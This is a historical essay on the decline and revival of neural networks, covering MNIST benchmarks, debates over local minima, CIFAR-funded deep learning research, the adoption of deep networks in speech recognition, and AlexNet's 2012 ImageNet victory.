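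A phrase in a paper's title can seem to affect its acceptance purely by chance. Suppose a conference accepts a third of its submissions, and 20 of the submitted papers have a certain phrase in their titles. Even if the phrase makes no difference, there is about a 15% chance that the conference will accept four or fewer of those 20 papers. Anyone who checks hundreds of phrases will therefore find many that seem to help or hurt.

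A real correlation would still have several possible causes. Reviewers may have rejected good papers because they disliked the method. Submissions on neural networks may have been weaker on average, if the strongest theorists had moved to other subjects. Experienced authors may have stopped using a term as general as "neural networks" in their titles, leaving it to newcomers. To separate these explanations, someone would have to compare papers of similar quality, for example by sending reviewers the same paper under different titles.

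NeurIPS still accepted neural network papers in 2000. ML Anthology's list of that year's accepted papers, *NeurIPS 2000*, includes "A Neural Probabilistic Language Model" by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, an ancestor of today's language models. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the online notebook page *neural nets*, remembers such papers "virtually disappearing" from the proceedings. That is an exaggeration, but it supports the general claim that neural networks fell out of favour. John Platt's co-authorship of the 2003 paper also supports the claim, because he had invented a widely used fast way to train support vector machines and had no obvious reason to complain that people favoured them.

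Students learned the field's opinion of neural networks in their courses. The historian Haigh recalls in Communications of the ACM that computer scientists in the mid-1990s saw neural networks as new and exciting. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes a 2008 artificial intelligence course at Princeton whose lectures and textbook gave the article's writer the impression that neural networks were a backwater.

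### Error rates on handwritten digits

MNIST contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. LeCun compiled it with Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges, who both worked on support vector machines, so neither side could complain about the choice of test. The results below come from Simard and colleagues; *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998), by LeCun, Bottou, Bengio and Patrick Haffner; and *Training Invariant Support Vector Machines* (2002), by Dennis DeCoste and Bernhard Schölkopf.

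| Published | Method | Added distorted images? | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Support vector machine | No | 1.1% |
| 1998 | Convolutional network (LeNet-5) | No | 0.95% |
| 1998 | Support vector machine | Yes | 0.8% |
| 1998 | Convolutional network (LeNet-5) | Yes | 0.8% |
| 1998 | Three convolutional networks combined | Yes | 0.7% |
| 2002 | Support vector machine | Yes | 0.6% |
| 2003 | Ordinary two-layer network | No | 1.6% |
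| 2003 | Ordinary two-layer network | Yes | 0.7% |
| 2003 | Convolutional network | Yes | 0.4% |

An error rate of 0.8% means 80 mistakes on the test images, and chance could easily change that by about nine, so the two methods were level in 1998. The support vector machine may have been slightly ahead in 2002, but the convolutional network retook the lead in 2003 with half as many errors as the best LeNet-5. In 1998 the most accurate support vector machine also needed dozens of times as much calculation as LeNet-5 to read each digit, which mattered to a company reading millions of cheques.

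For most machine-learning researchers, though, the ordinary network is the more relevant comparison. Every unit in its middle layer receives every pixel, so its design does not reflect which pixels are neighbours. It would learn just as well if the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same way, and so would a support vector machine with the kernel described above. Without distorted training images, the support vector machine misclassified about 1.1% of the test images and the ordinary network 1.6%. A researcher whose data were medical records or customer accounts could not use a convolutional network, and had good reason to try a support vector machine first.

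The largest improvement came from expanding the training data. Simard and colleagues made extra images by shifting each pixel in a smooth random pattern, to imitate the small uncontrolled movements of a writer's hand. This cut the ordinary network's error rate from 1.6% to 0.7%, a larger change than the difference between the best ordinary network and the best convolutional one. They concluded that MNIST was too small for most methods to learn from properly.

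The results justified using support vector machines for many problems, but not losing interest in convolutional networks, which were never far behind on the MNIST digit images and had the lowest error rate by 2003. LeCun is right that "the performance was there" for this kind of task. Both methods already classified more than 99% of MNIST digits correctly, so the dataset could not show how large the advantage of convolutional networks would become on harder images. Finding that out required computing power and data that nobody yet had.

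### The fear of poor local minima

Many researchers also objected to neural networks on theoretical grounds. They believed that backpropagation would usually get large networks stuck at a poor local minimum. Minsky had made the same objection to Werbos in the early 1970s. The problem looked worse when neural networks were compared with support vector machines, which have a single optimum.

Mathematical results gave the belief some support. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training even a network of three threshold units is NP-complete, which means there is probably no fast method that always finds suitable weights when they exist. Peter Auer, Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth showed in *Exponentially Many Local Minima for Single Neurons* (1996) that the number of local minima in training a single smooth unit can grow exponentially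 with the number of inputs. Both results concern the worst case. The 1996 proof used examples constructed to produce many minima, and neither theorem establishes how hard training is on data such as digits or speech.

LeCun told Fridman that textbooks written before deep learning warned readers away from non-convex problems because nothing guaranteed that training would succeed. The worry seems natural if one pictures the error as a mountain landscape, where a walker who always goes downhill soon ends up in a hollow. But that intuition may not carry over to neural networks, because a landscape has only two horizontal directions, while even LeNet-5 had about 60,000 weights.

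The number of weights matters because each weight adds a direction, and a local minimum must curve upwards in all of them. If a flat point curves up in some directions and down in others, it is a saddle point, and training can escape by going down. Suppose each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others. Then one flat point in four would be a local minimum in a network with two weights, and about one in a million in a network with 20. This assumption does not hold in real networks, so the calculation does not prove that large networks have no poor minima, but it shows why a two-dimensional picture is a bad guide to them.

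Hinton has charged that hardly anyone who repeated the belief that neural networks get stuck in poor local minima had tested it. They could easily have done so by training the same network many times from different random weights and checking whether some attempts finished with a much higher error. The charge is largely fair, though the people who did train networks had published what they found. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams wrote in their 1986 *Nature* paper that networks very rarely got stuck in poor local minima. They had seen it happen only in networks with barely enough connections for the task, and adding a few more connections provided ways around these minima. LeCun and his co-authors wrote in 1998 that local minima did not seem to be a problem in practice and called this something of a theoretical mystery.

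Earlier papers had reported local minima in the small exclusive-or network, on which many people had watched training fail. In *XOR Has No Local Minima* (1998), Leonard Hamey proved that it has none. Training that seemed stuck in one must have been held up by something else, such as a nearly flat region where progress is very slow.

Systematic tests on realistic data came only in 2014 and 2015, when neural networks were already succeeding:

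- Yann Dauphin and colleagues, in *Identifying and Attacking the Saddle Point Problem in High-Dimensional Non-Convex Optimization* (2014), searched for flat points in small networks trained on reduced images. They measured the share of directions that curved downwards at each one. The higher the error at a flat point, the larger this share was. The points with high error were therefore saddle points, and those that resembled true minima had low error.
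- Ian Goodfellow, Oriol Vinyals and Andrew Saxe, in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems* (2015), drew a straight line from a network's starting weights to its trained weights and measured the error along it. For a range of successful networks the error mostly fell smoothly, with no serious barrier on the way.
- Anna Choromanska and colleagues, including LeCun, ran the simple test in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2015). They trained networks of several sizes on shrunken MNIST digits, many times each. Small networks sometimes finished with poor results. As the networks grew, the results became both better and more alike.

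Each of these tests has limits. Goodfellow and colleagues could draw their line only after training had found a good solution, so their method could not detect networks that fail. Choromanska and colleagues also offered a theory, borrowed from the physics of disordered magnets, which predicts that nearly all the local minima of a large network are about equally good. It depends on assumptions that real networks do not satisfy, such as that different paths through the network are independent. The experiments are stronger evidence than the theory. The repeated-training test used such small images that a laboratory in the late 1990s could have run a version of it, but no one then thought the answer was in doubt.

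The sceptics' networks really did stop improving, and in the small networks of the period, a poor minimum could be the reason. Textbooks at the time advised keeping networks small to avoid fitting noise, which made poor minima more likely. Starting weights that were too small also slowed training in networks with many layers, and a network that is learning extremely slowly looks the same as one that is stuck. The sceptics were wrong to conclude that larger networks would be worse.

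Theorists have since proved some of what the experiments suggested. In *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Simon Du and colleagues showed that training drives the error on the training examples to zero if the network is wide enough, though the widths in the proof are far larger than anyone uses. Smaller networks can have poor local minima. In *Spurious Local Minima Are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2018), Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir often found them when training networks with six to 20 middle units, exactly as many as the task required. Adding one or two more units made them much rarer, as Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had reported in 1986.

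## The Canadian programme and the change in speech recognition

In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a mostly publicly funded body that supports groups of researchers at different universities, agreed to pay for a programme on neural networks led by Geoffrey Hinton. At the time, most machine-learning researchers preferred support vector machines and Bayesian methods. By 2012 the speech recognition groups at Microsoft, IBM and Google had switched to neural networks, before most computer vision researchers did.

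### What CIFAR paid for

About 15 people, including computer scientists and biologists, met a CIFAR official in Vancouver to argue for the programme, which they called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. CIFAR gave them about $10 million over ten years, or roughly $1 million a year, compared with about $14 million a year for DARPA's neural network programme in the late 1980s.

The proposal's stated aim was to find out how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to build machines that learn in similar ways (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). The early members included Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng. CIFAR's *Our Story* also mentions neuroscientists, physicists and psychologists. At the programme's 2007 summer school, Hinton and Bengio taught methods for training networks. Other speakers covered illusions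 of lightness and what happens when each eye sees a different image.

LeCun told Mitchell more bluntly that the group wanted to revive the machine-learning community's interest in neural networks. Both aims may have been real, but a funder could support the study of the brain without deciding whether machine-learning researchers were right about neural networks. Mel Silverman, the official who recommended the programme, was a physician by training and had no stake in that argument. He was impressed by how the others went quiet when Hinton spoke, so he too was relying partly on reputation.

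The money also paid for teaching. The first summer school, in 2005, lasted a week and had 28 participants. CIFAR recalls that deep learning was then absent from mainstream university courses and poorly represented at AI conferences.

### Training one layer at a time

The group wanted to train networks with many layers, which backpropagation did badly. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by each unit's slope as it passes the signal back through the layers, and the smooth units of the 1980s have a slope of at most 0.25. Along a chain of eight such units joined by weights of 1, the signal shrinks to less than 1/65,000 of its original size, so the earliest weights hardly change.

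In 2006 Hinton and his colleagues published a way around this. They trained each layer separately before using backpropagation on the whole network. Each layer was a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simpler version of the network that Hinton had preferred to backpropagation in the early 1980s. It has visible units, which hold the data, and hidden units, which learn features of the data. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, but units of the same kind do not connect to each other. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, describe the training:

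1. Set the visible units to a training example, such as the pixels of a handwritten digit. Each hidden unit then switches on with a probability that depends on its weighted total.
2. Run the connections in reverse, so that the hidden units produce a reconstruction of the example on the visible units.
3. Work out the hidden units again from the reconstruction.
4. Compare the two passes for each connection. If the units at both ends were on for the real example but not for the reconstruction, raise the weight slightly. If it was the other way round, lower it.
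5. After many examples, freeze these weights and use the hidden units' states as the data for training the next layer.

None of these steps needs labels, so the network can learn from images without anyone saying what they show. When all the layers are in place, researchers add an output layer and use backpropagation on labelled examples to adjust the weights slightly. Researchers hoped that layers that could reconstruct their input would already have found useful features, such as pen strokes, and would give backpropagation a much better start than random weights.

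Under certain conditions, each new layer provably improves a lower limit on the probability that the network assigns to its training data. Hinton and colleagues called this result reassuring, but pointed out that it does not show the features are useful for recognising anything and does not cover the shortcut in steps 2 and 3. The result probably still helped in a field that had turned away from neural networks partly because they lacked a theory.

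People outside the group noticed the new training method. David Corfield, a philosopher who worked with kernel researchers in Tübingen, attended the NIPS conference in December 2006 and wrote in *Back from NIPS 2006* (2006) that neural networks had seemed past their prime, but that the new way to train deep ones had revived interest. A year later Hinton taught the method in an official tutorial at the conference. According to the outline, *2007 NIPS Tutorial* (2007), he included results on MNIST digits for methods that ignore which pixels are neighbours. Support vector machines had earlier beaten ordinary networks on that version of the task.

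### The 2007 workshop and the new name

LeCun, Hinton and Bengio also proposed a workshop on deep learning for the 2007 NIPS conference. The workshop organisers turned it down, but the group held it anyway with money from CIFAR. LeCun calls it a "pirate workshop", says hundreds of people came, and regards it as the rebirth of the field.

The meeting was less rebellious than that suggests. NIPS advertised it on its own website, on a page called *Neuro-Thursday*, as a "Deep Learning Satellite Meeting" on the afternoon of 6 December. Entry was free, and so was a bus afterwards to Whistler, where the official workshops took place. According to a blog post from the time, *NIPS workshops extended to 3 days*, there were too many interesting workshops to fit into two days. A workshop on open-source software had also met as a satellite in 2005, after NIPS left it out of the programme, according to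 Marginally Interesting's *NIPS outcome and MLOSS Workshop* (2008).

A shortage of space explains why the organisers refused some workshops, but not why they refused this one. A reader of the blog post asked why and got no reply. If LeCun's attendance figure is right, the organisers at least badly underestimated the demand.

LeCun thinks the workshop mainly affected peer review. Before it, he says, conferences rejected most of the group's papers because nobody wanted to hear about neural networks. From about 2007 or 2008, enough people were interested that some reviewers knew the subject. They could judge the work better, though they also had more reason to like it. By 2009, ICML, the other main machine-learning conference, had a workshop on learning features with deep networks (ICML, 2009).

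The group chose the name "deep learning" because "neural networks" had become a subject of mockery. LeCun says that they also wanted a broader term for any learning machine with several nonlinear steps, and that nobody remembers who thought of the name. The NIPS advertisement for the satellite meeting mentions "neural nets" only once, in brackets, as an example of a deep architecture. According to LeCun, perceptron researchers had also renamed their work in the late 1960s, when they continued much the same research but called it adaptive filtering or statistical pattern recognition.

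A new name could help only with people who judged work by its label, and the group evidently thought there were many of them. The new name and the new training method spread at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much difference the name made.

### Right about depth, wrong about the obstacle

Training one layer at a time turned out to be unnecessary for many tasks. In *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013) reported that, with plenty of labelled data, this method mainly gives the starting weights roughly the right size. Researchers can do that more easily by choosing random weights on a suitable scale.

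A different kind of unit, the rectified linear unit, also helped. It outputs its total if the total is positive, and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 whenever it is active, so in a chain of eight active units joined by weights of 1, the error signal reaches the start at full strength.

LeCun told Mitchell that the whole group had been "obsessed" with learning from unlabelled data because they thought very deep networks could not be trained without it. They were right that deep networks would work, but Hinton told Mitchell they had not realised that the main problem was a lack of data and computing power.

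Their mistake was hard to find by experiment. Deng and colleagues recall that training was so slow, even on graphics processors, that nobody could run enough tests to learn which parts of the recipe mattered. They describe the recipe as a set of intuitive guesses, each with little evidence behind it. The sceptics had never tested their belief that large networks would get stuck in poor local minima. The dissenters also held an untested belief, but it led them to keep experimenting.

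### Schmidhuber's group and the dispute over credit

Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland had already dropped a similar method in the 1990s. The group worked on recurrent networks, which receive their own earlier state as part of their input and so can handle sequences such as speech. Training one over 100 time steps is like training a network with 100 layers. If the error signal shrinks by 10% at each step, less than 0.003% of it remains after 100 steps.

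In the early 1990s Schmidhuber dealt with this by training a stack of recurrent networks one level at a time without labels. In 1997 he and Sepp Hochreiter published a better solution, long short-term memory (LSTM). An LSTM network has memory cells that keep their values from one step to the next, so the error signal can pass back through them without shrinking. Learned gates control when new information enters a cell and when the rest of the network can read it. Schmidhuber (2015) writes in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* that his group then largely gave up the earlier method.

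The group was also early to use graphics processors. In 2010 it used one to train an ordinary deep network with only backpropagation and distorted training images, and the network set a record on the MNIST digits. In 2011 the group's convolutional networks won a contest for recognising traffic signs. Schmidhuber reports that the networks made half as many errors as people did and a third as many as the nearest competing system, which LeCun had co-authored.

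In a 2015 review of deep learning in *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote that researchers brought together by CIFAR had revived interest in deep networks around 2006. Schmidhuber disputed how the review assigned credit, objecting that they mostly cited their own work. The omissions he listed included Alexey Ivakhnenko's 1971 description of a trained eight-layer network, the inventors of backpropagation, and his own group's results. He added that other researchers had used the term "deep learning" in 1986 and 2000.

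Schmidhuber has an obvious interest in the matter, and earlier work did not necessarily influence what came later. Ivakhnenko, for instance, fitted his layers with a statistical method quite unlike backpropagation, so his work did not solve the problem that troubled the Canadian group. Hinton also has a grievance. He told Mitchell how he had used fast-changing weights in 1973, then added, evidently as a joke, that Schmidhuber had invented them in the 1990s. But Hinton never published the 1973 work.

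Schmidhuber is still right on his main point, that neural networks did not survive on Canadian money alone. Swiss, German and European Union funds supported his research from the early 1990s. The 2010 record was also good evidence that deep networks could work without layer-by-layer training, at a time when much of the Canadian group still thought it essential.

### How a speech recogniser worked

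Speech recognition had used the same basic design for decades. A recogniser cut a recording into short frames and treated each word as a series of states, each a sound or part of one. A hidden Markov model gave the probability that the speaker stayed in the same state or moved to the next one between frames. A Gaussian mixture model, a sum of bell-shaped curves, measured how well each frame fitted each state.

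Suppose the recogniser is testing whether a recording of three frames is the word "see", which has the states "s" and "ee". The Gaussian mixtures give these scores:

| Frame | Fit with "s" | Fit with "ee" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

If the speaker moved to "ee" in the second frame, the score is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.432. If the speaker moved in the third frame, the score is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.216, so the earlier move fits better. A real system also multiplies by the probabilities of staying or moving and the probability of the word in its context, then compares the result with the scores for other words.

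The system learned all these numbers from recordings. Hinton and colleagues call the 1970s training algorithm that made this possible the biggest single advance in the history of speech recognition. Hidden Markov models had already outperformed symbolic AI's large systems of hand-written rules at speech. Hinton told Galanos that this troubled Allen Newell, who thought of the models as really dumb. Newell took the result seriously and wanted to know why a simple method with a learning algorithm had done better.

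### The neural hybrids of about 1990

Around 1990 several researchers replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a neural network and left the rest of the recogniser as it was. The network took a few frames as input and estimated the probability of each state. The recogniser then divided this probability by the state's overall frequency to get a score like those in the table.

These hybrids worked, but they had only one layer of hidden units, and they did not improve performance enough to displace the Gaussian mixtures that researchers had spent years refining. Hinton and colleagues say that neither the computers nor the training methods of the time could handle many layers and large amounts of data. The networks remained in use mainly to supply extra features to the standard system.

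Some of the early designs were also poor. Researchers tried convolutional networks that applied the same filters at different moments in time, although the hidden Markov model already handled differences in timing. Applying the filters across neighbouring sound frequencies works much better, because it helps with differences between speakers' voices. Deng and colleagues reported this only after researchers had returned to the method some 20 years later.

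Researchers had a theoretical reason to keep trying neural networks. Speech comes from a few moving parts, such as the tongue and lips, so the sounds a person can make fill only a small, curved region of all possible sounds. Bell-shaped curves describe such regions inefficiently. Hinton and colleagues compare this to describing the surface of a sphere, which takes a few numbers with the right formula but a great many bell-shaped curves.

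Speech researchers had tried neural networks on the same tasks as the rival method, which did about as well or better. They therefore had better grounds for setting neural networks aside than most machine learning researchers did. Their agreement looks much more like a response to shared evidence than like researchers following one another.

### From Toronto to Android

In 2009 two of Hinton's students, George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed, built a hybrid with up to eight hidden layers and a few thousand units in each. They trained it one layer at a time and then with backpropagation. They tested it on TIMIT, a standard collection of recorded sentences in which experts have labelled each sound. The hybrid did only slightly better than the best previous single system, which Li Deng and a colleague had developed at Microsoft.

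Microsoft researchers compared the errors of the two systems and found them very different, which suggested that the network was picking up something the older model missed. They went on to study the method further, although Deng had good reason to look for faults in the result. That December, Deng helped to organise a workshop on deep learning for speech at NIPS. Hinton recalls telling about a thousand people at the conference to buy Nvidia graphics processors, because they made deep learning programs run about 30 times as fast.

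The decisive results came from larger tasks. At Microsoft, Seide, Li and Yu tested a deep network on recorded telephone calls (*Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, 2011). The network got 18.5% of the words wrong, a third fewer than the 27.4% for a well-trained Gaussian mixture system. An earlier test of the same type of network system on less data had cut errors by only 16%. Supporters of neural networks had long predicted that the networks' advantage would grow with the amount of data, which Minsky and Papert had doubted.

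Much of the successful system was old. Seide and colleagues describe it as a combination of the classic neural hybrid, the new layer-by-layer training and a standard technique that gives a sound different states depending on its neighbours. That technique requires a network with thousands of outputs instead of a few dozen. Deng and colleagues list it among the main reasons for the improvement, along with greater depth, better starting weights and faster hardware.

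In 2012 researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM jointly published their conclusions about deep networks in speech recognition. Three of the groups had tested the networks on five large-vocabulary tasks. The networks did well against highly tuned Gaussian mixture systems on all five and beat the best previous results by a large margin on some. The same year Google put a neural network into speech recognition on Android phones, and Hinton thought Android had caught up with Apple's Siri as a result.

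### Why speech changed before vision

Speech researchers could adopt neural networks relatively easily, by replacing the component that scores the frames and keeping the rest of the recogniser largely unchanged. A sceptical engineer could swap the network in, run the usual test and compare the error rates without accepting a new theory of speech or discarding years of work on the other parts.

They also had the data. Hinton says DARPA's speech projects had produced large collections of recordings because the agency wanted to compare systems, so speech researchers had millions of training examples when vision researchers did not. Speech was also an easier problem than vision. Hinton describes it as vision with only one or two pixels that change rather fast.

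The field's own history probably also helped speech researchers accept deep networks. They had already given up hand-written rules for a method that learned from data, and many of them remembered the hybrids of 1990, which combined neural networks with hidden Markov models, so a deep network was a larger version of something they knew. By contrast, most people in computer vision had never heard of convolutional networks, by LeCun's account.

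Even in speech recognition, good results did not always persuade companies to adopt neural networks. Schmidhuber says that his group's LSTM networks outperformed traditional recognisers on certain tasks in 2007, two years before the Toronto result, but the large companies did not switch then. Those tasks may have been too narrow to convince them. The Toronto group also had a partner inside Microsoft who understood the existing systems and could get the method tested on commercial problems.

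Most of this account comes from people on the winning side, who may have forgotten some of the resistance. The sequence of events still suggests that speech researchers were unusually willing to follow the evidence. A slight improvement on a small benchmark persuaded major laboratories to investigate neural networks, and they committed to the approach as results on larger tasks came in. Their experience also made the ImageNet result of 2012 more convincing to technology companies. Hinton says the companies already knew neural networks worked for speech, so when they saw the same approach succeed with images, they realised it was not a trick limited to one problem.

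## Computer vision and the reversal of 2012

Computer vision is the branch of AI that extracts information from images, such as which objects a photograph shows. At the start of 2012, nearly all leading vision researchers built their systems around hand-designed features. That October a neural network won the field's largest contest by a wide margin, and the leading groups began to change their methods within about a year.

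### Features designed by hand

A cloud passing in front of the sun changes every pixel in a photograph, although the objects are the same. Vision researchers therefore converted images into features, measurements meant to stay much the same when the lighting or position changes. Two especially popular kinds were SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), which David Lowe introduced in 1999, and HOG (histograms of oriented gradients), which Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs introduced in 2005 to find pedestrians.

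Both methods record the directions in which brightness changes. Suppose the pixels to the left and right of a point have brightnesses of 100 and 130, and the pixels above and below it have brightnesses of 90 and 130. Brightness rises by 30 from left to right and by 40 from top to bottom. By Pythagoras's theorem, the overall change has a strength of 50, and it points down and to the right. SIFT sorts directions into eight groups, so it adds 50 to the total for the group that includes this direction. It keeps separate totals for each of the 16 squares in a four-by-four grid, which gives 128 numbers to describe one patch of the image.

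If every pixel becomes brighter by 20, the differences between pixels stay the same, and so do the 128 numbers. If the contrast doubles, all the numbers double, but SIFT rescales them to a standard length, which cancels the effect.

A typical system for recognising objects used these features in four steps:

1. Compute the features for hundreds of patches in each training image.
2. Sort the patches from all the images into, say, 1,000 groups of similar patches. This step needs no labels.
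3. Describe each image by how many of its patches fall into each group.
4. Train a classifier, usually a support vector machine, to predict the labels from these counts.

In lecture slides from July 2013, LeCun (2013) described the standard vision system of 2006 to 2012 as a fixed stage followed by one trained without labels and one trained with them. He drew the speech recognisers of the 1990s and 2000s the same way. Only the last stage learned from the labels, as in Rosenblatt's perceptron, so a system that confused two objects could not learn new features to tell them apart.

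This was a sensible approach for the data people had. Labelled image collections usually contained tens of thousands of pictures at most, and a network that has to learn that lighting doesn't matter needs more examples than a system designed to ignore it. Engineers could also inspect and improve each stage separately. But designing good features took experts a great deal of work, as LeCun noted in his slides.

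Neural networks had not beaten these systems on the tests that vision researchers cared about most. Convolutional networks had been detecting faces since 1993, according to workshop slides by LeCun (2013), and they read handwritten digits very well. But Hinton told Mitchell that vision researchers dismissed digits as "not real vision" and said networks would never cope with high-resolution pictures from the web. The researchers were right about the results so far, but had little basis for saying "never". Jitendra Malik, a leading vision researcher at Berkeley and one of the sceptics, recalls telling Hinton that results on the realistic image collections the field already used would change people's minds.

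### The scene-labelling paper

In late 2011 LeCun's group submitted a paper to the 2012 meeting of CVPR, the leading computer vision conference. The paper described a system that labelled every pixel in a photograph with the kind of object it belonged to. This is difficult because a grey pixel could be part of a road, a building or a cloud, and only the surrounding pixels show which.

The published version, *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers* (Farabet, Couprie and colleagues, 2012), describes how the system applied the same convolutional network to three copies of the image at different sizes, so that each pixel's description covered both its immediate neighbourhood and much of the scene. A hand-written rule then grouped pixels into segments, with small segments inside larger ones, as a window is inside a wall. A second, smaller network estimated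 the mix of objects in each segment. For each pixel, the system chose whichever segment containing it had the purest mix. If a small segment seemed to be all building and a larger one half building and half sky, it used the small one.

The paper reported the share of pixels labelled correctly on three standard tests:

| Test | Best earlier result | LeCun's group |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Background (8 kinds of object) | 79.4% | 79.5% |
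| SIFT Flow (33 kinds) | 76.9% | 78.5% |
| Barcelona (170 kinds) | 66.9% | 67.8% |

The improvements in accuracy were small. On the Stanford test, which has only 715 images, the system led by a tenth of a percentage point, and the network without the segments scored 77.5%, behind two earlier systems. The gain in speed was much larger. The system labelled an image in about a second, while its closest rival on the Stanford test took between ten seconds and ten minutes. Farabet and colleagues acknowledged that their newer processor might have given them an unfair advantage. Even so, their learned features had matched the best hand-designed ones with much less computing time. The result deserved a place at a vision conference, though it did not prove that hand-designed features were obsolete.

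LeCun told Mitchell that all three reviews were "incredibly negative". He recalled a reviewer asking why anyone would learn features that could be wired in by hand. Mostly, he said, the reviewers did not believe that a method they had never heard of could work so well. In *Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning*, Hinton describes a different objection, that the paper revealed nothing about computer vision because everything in the system was learned. The 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* likewise states that CVPR rejected LeCun's paper because a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

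Researchers can answer disbelief by releasing their code or testing the system on new images. No test result could have answered the complaint about insight, because even a perfect learned system would not have shown researchers how to design one. The complaint makes some sense if the conference exists to understand vision, much as Vapnik cared more about understanding learning than about solving practical problems, but less if it exists to build machines that can see. The complaint was also inaccurate, because the rule that produced the segments was hand-written.

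Almost all the evidence for what the reviewers wrote comes from LeCun and his allies. Hinton's account is second-hand, since he did not co-write the rejected paper. He co-wrote the 2017 reprint, so the two versions of the complaint about insight are not independent. Neither the reviews nor a reply from the conference chairs appears to be public.

LeCun also wrote to a programme chair, apparently Serge Belongie, that there was no point in machine-learning researchers submitting papers to CVPR because nobody there understood their work, and that he would tell his student not to bother. LeCun had been a programme chair of the conference himself and knew that Belongie could not change the outcome. Belongie later helped to survey authors about that year's reviews. Khosla, Hoiem and Belongie (2013) concluded in *Analysis of Reviews for CVPR 2012* that most reviewers worked hard, but that more than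 a few reviews were poor, at least in the surveyed authors' opinion. The reviews LeCun received may therefore have been partly an ordinary failure of peer review.

ICML, the machine-learning conference, accepted the paper for its meeting that June. Its reviewers were more likely to understand convolutional networks, though by 2012 they may also have been more sympathetic. Reviewers at machine-learning conferences had not always welcomed neural network papers either. Hinton says that an ICML reviewer told Bengio in about 2009 that such papers had no place there, and that NIPS once rejected one of his own papers because it had already accepted another on deep learning. Rejected authors remember such remarks much better than fair criticism, so these stories do not show how common the attitude was.

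### The ImageNet contest

Fei-Fei Li, a vision researcher who was hardly thinking about neural networks, created the decisive test. In 2007, while at Princeton, she began collecting pictures of every kind of object that people commonly encounter. Understanding AI reports that labelling them with student help would have taken more than 18 years. Li's team instead hired people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and finished in about two years. The resulting dataset, ImageNet, contained 14 million pictures in nearly 22,000 categories, each checked by three people.

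Many of Li's colleagues doubted that existing programs could benefit from so many pictures. A mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far", and in 2009 the CVPR conference accepted the ImageNet paper as a poster instead of a talk. Much of the field therefore underestimated large datasets as well as neural networks.

To attract interest, Li started an annual contest in 2010 with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. A program could make five guesses for each test image, and its top-five error was the share of images for which all five were wrong. Random guessing would give an error of 99.5%. Programs using support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, but progress was so slow that Li wondered whether the task was too hard for any existing method.

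LeCun realised that a convolutional network could win, according to Hinton, but the students and postdoctoral researchers in his laboratory all declined to try. At Toronto, Hinton's student Ilya Sutskever was sure that backpropagation would succeed on ImageNet and wanted another student, Alex Krizhevsky, to do it. Hinton told Mitchell that he himself "didn't really want to work on it". He bought Krizhevsky two Nvidia graphics processors, which Krizhevsky kept in his bedroom.

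The network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton built, later known as AlexNet, was similar in design to LeCun's networks of the 1990s but far larger. It had eight layers of learned weights: five were convolutional, and in the other three each unit received input from every unit in the layer before. It had 60 million weights, about 1,000 times as many as LeNet-5, and took five or six days to train on the two processors. The weights started at random values, without the layer-by-layer training that the Canadian group had earlier thought essential. Training was several times faster with rectified linear units than with the older smooth units.

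With so many weights, the network could have memorised peculiarities of the training images instead of learning to recognise objects. Its designers used two main methods to prevent this:

- **Altered images.** They trained the network on patches of 224 by 224 pixels, cut at random from images of 256 by 256. There are about 32 × 32 positions for a patch, and each patch can also be mirrored, so every image provided 2,048 slightly different examples. They also varied the colours.
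- **Dropout.** For each training example, they switched off a random half of the units in two of the layers. A unit could therefore not rely on particular other units being active, and had to learn something useful in many combinations. This roughly doubled the number of training steps.

The Toronto entry had a top-five error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. It averaged the predictions of several networks, some of which had also trained on additional ImageNet pictures. Without those pictures the error was 16.4%, still almost ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's.

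### Why the result was hard to dismiss

The contest's organisers chose the test images and kept the correct answers secret, so the Toronto group could not have picked a test that suited its network or adjusted the network to fit the answers. Its rivals prepared their own entries, so nobody could argue that the group had only beaten badly tuned versions of the older methods.

Chance could not explain the margin either. With more than 100,000 test images, it typically shifts an error rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point, and the gap was nearly 11 points. According to Hinton, the standard systems had levelled off at about 25% error, so there was little reason to expect more work on them to close the gap.

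Other researchers could also run the method, because Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton released the code that made training fast on graphics processors, which were ordinary gaming hardware. The Toronto group also tested a network on the 2010 version of the contest, whose correct answers were public, and got an error of 17.0%.

Krizhevsky presented the result to a full room in October 2012, at a workshop in Florence during the European Conference on Computer Vision. LeCun told Mitchell that Krizhevsky did not explain what a convolutional network was, and that only a handful of people there knew. Li, who had flown in from California, later wrote that most of her colleagues had seen the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass".

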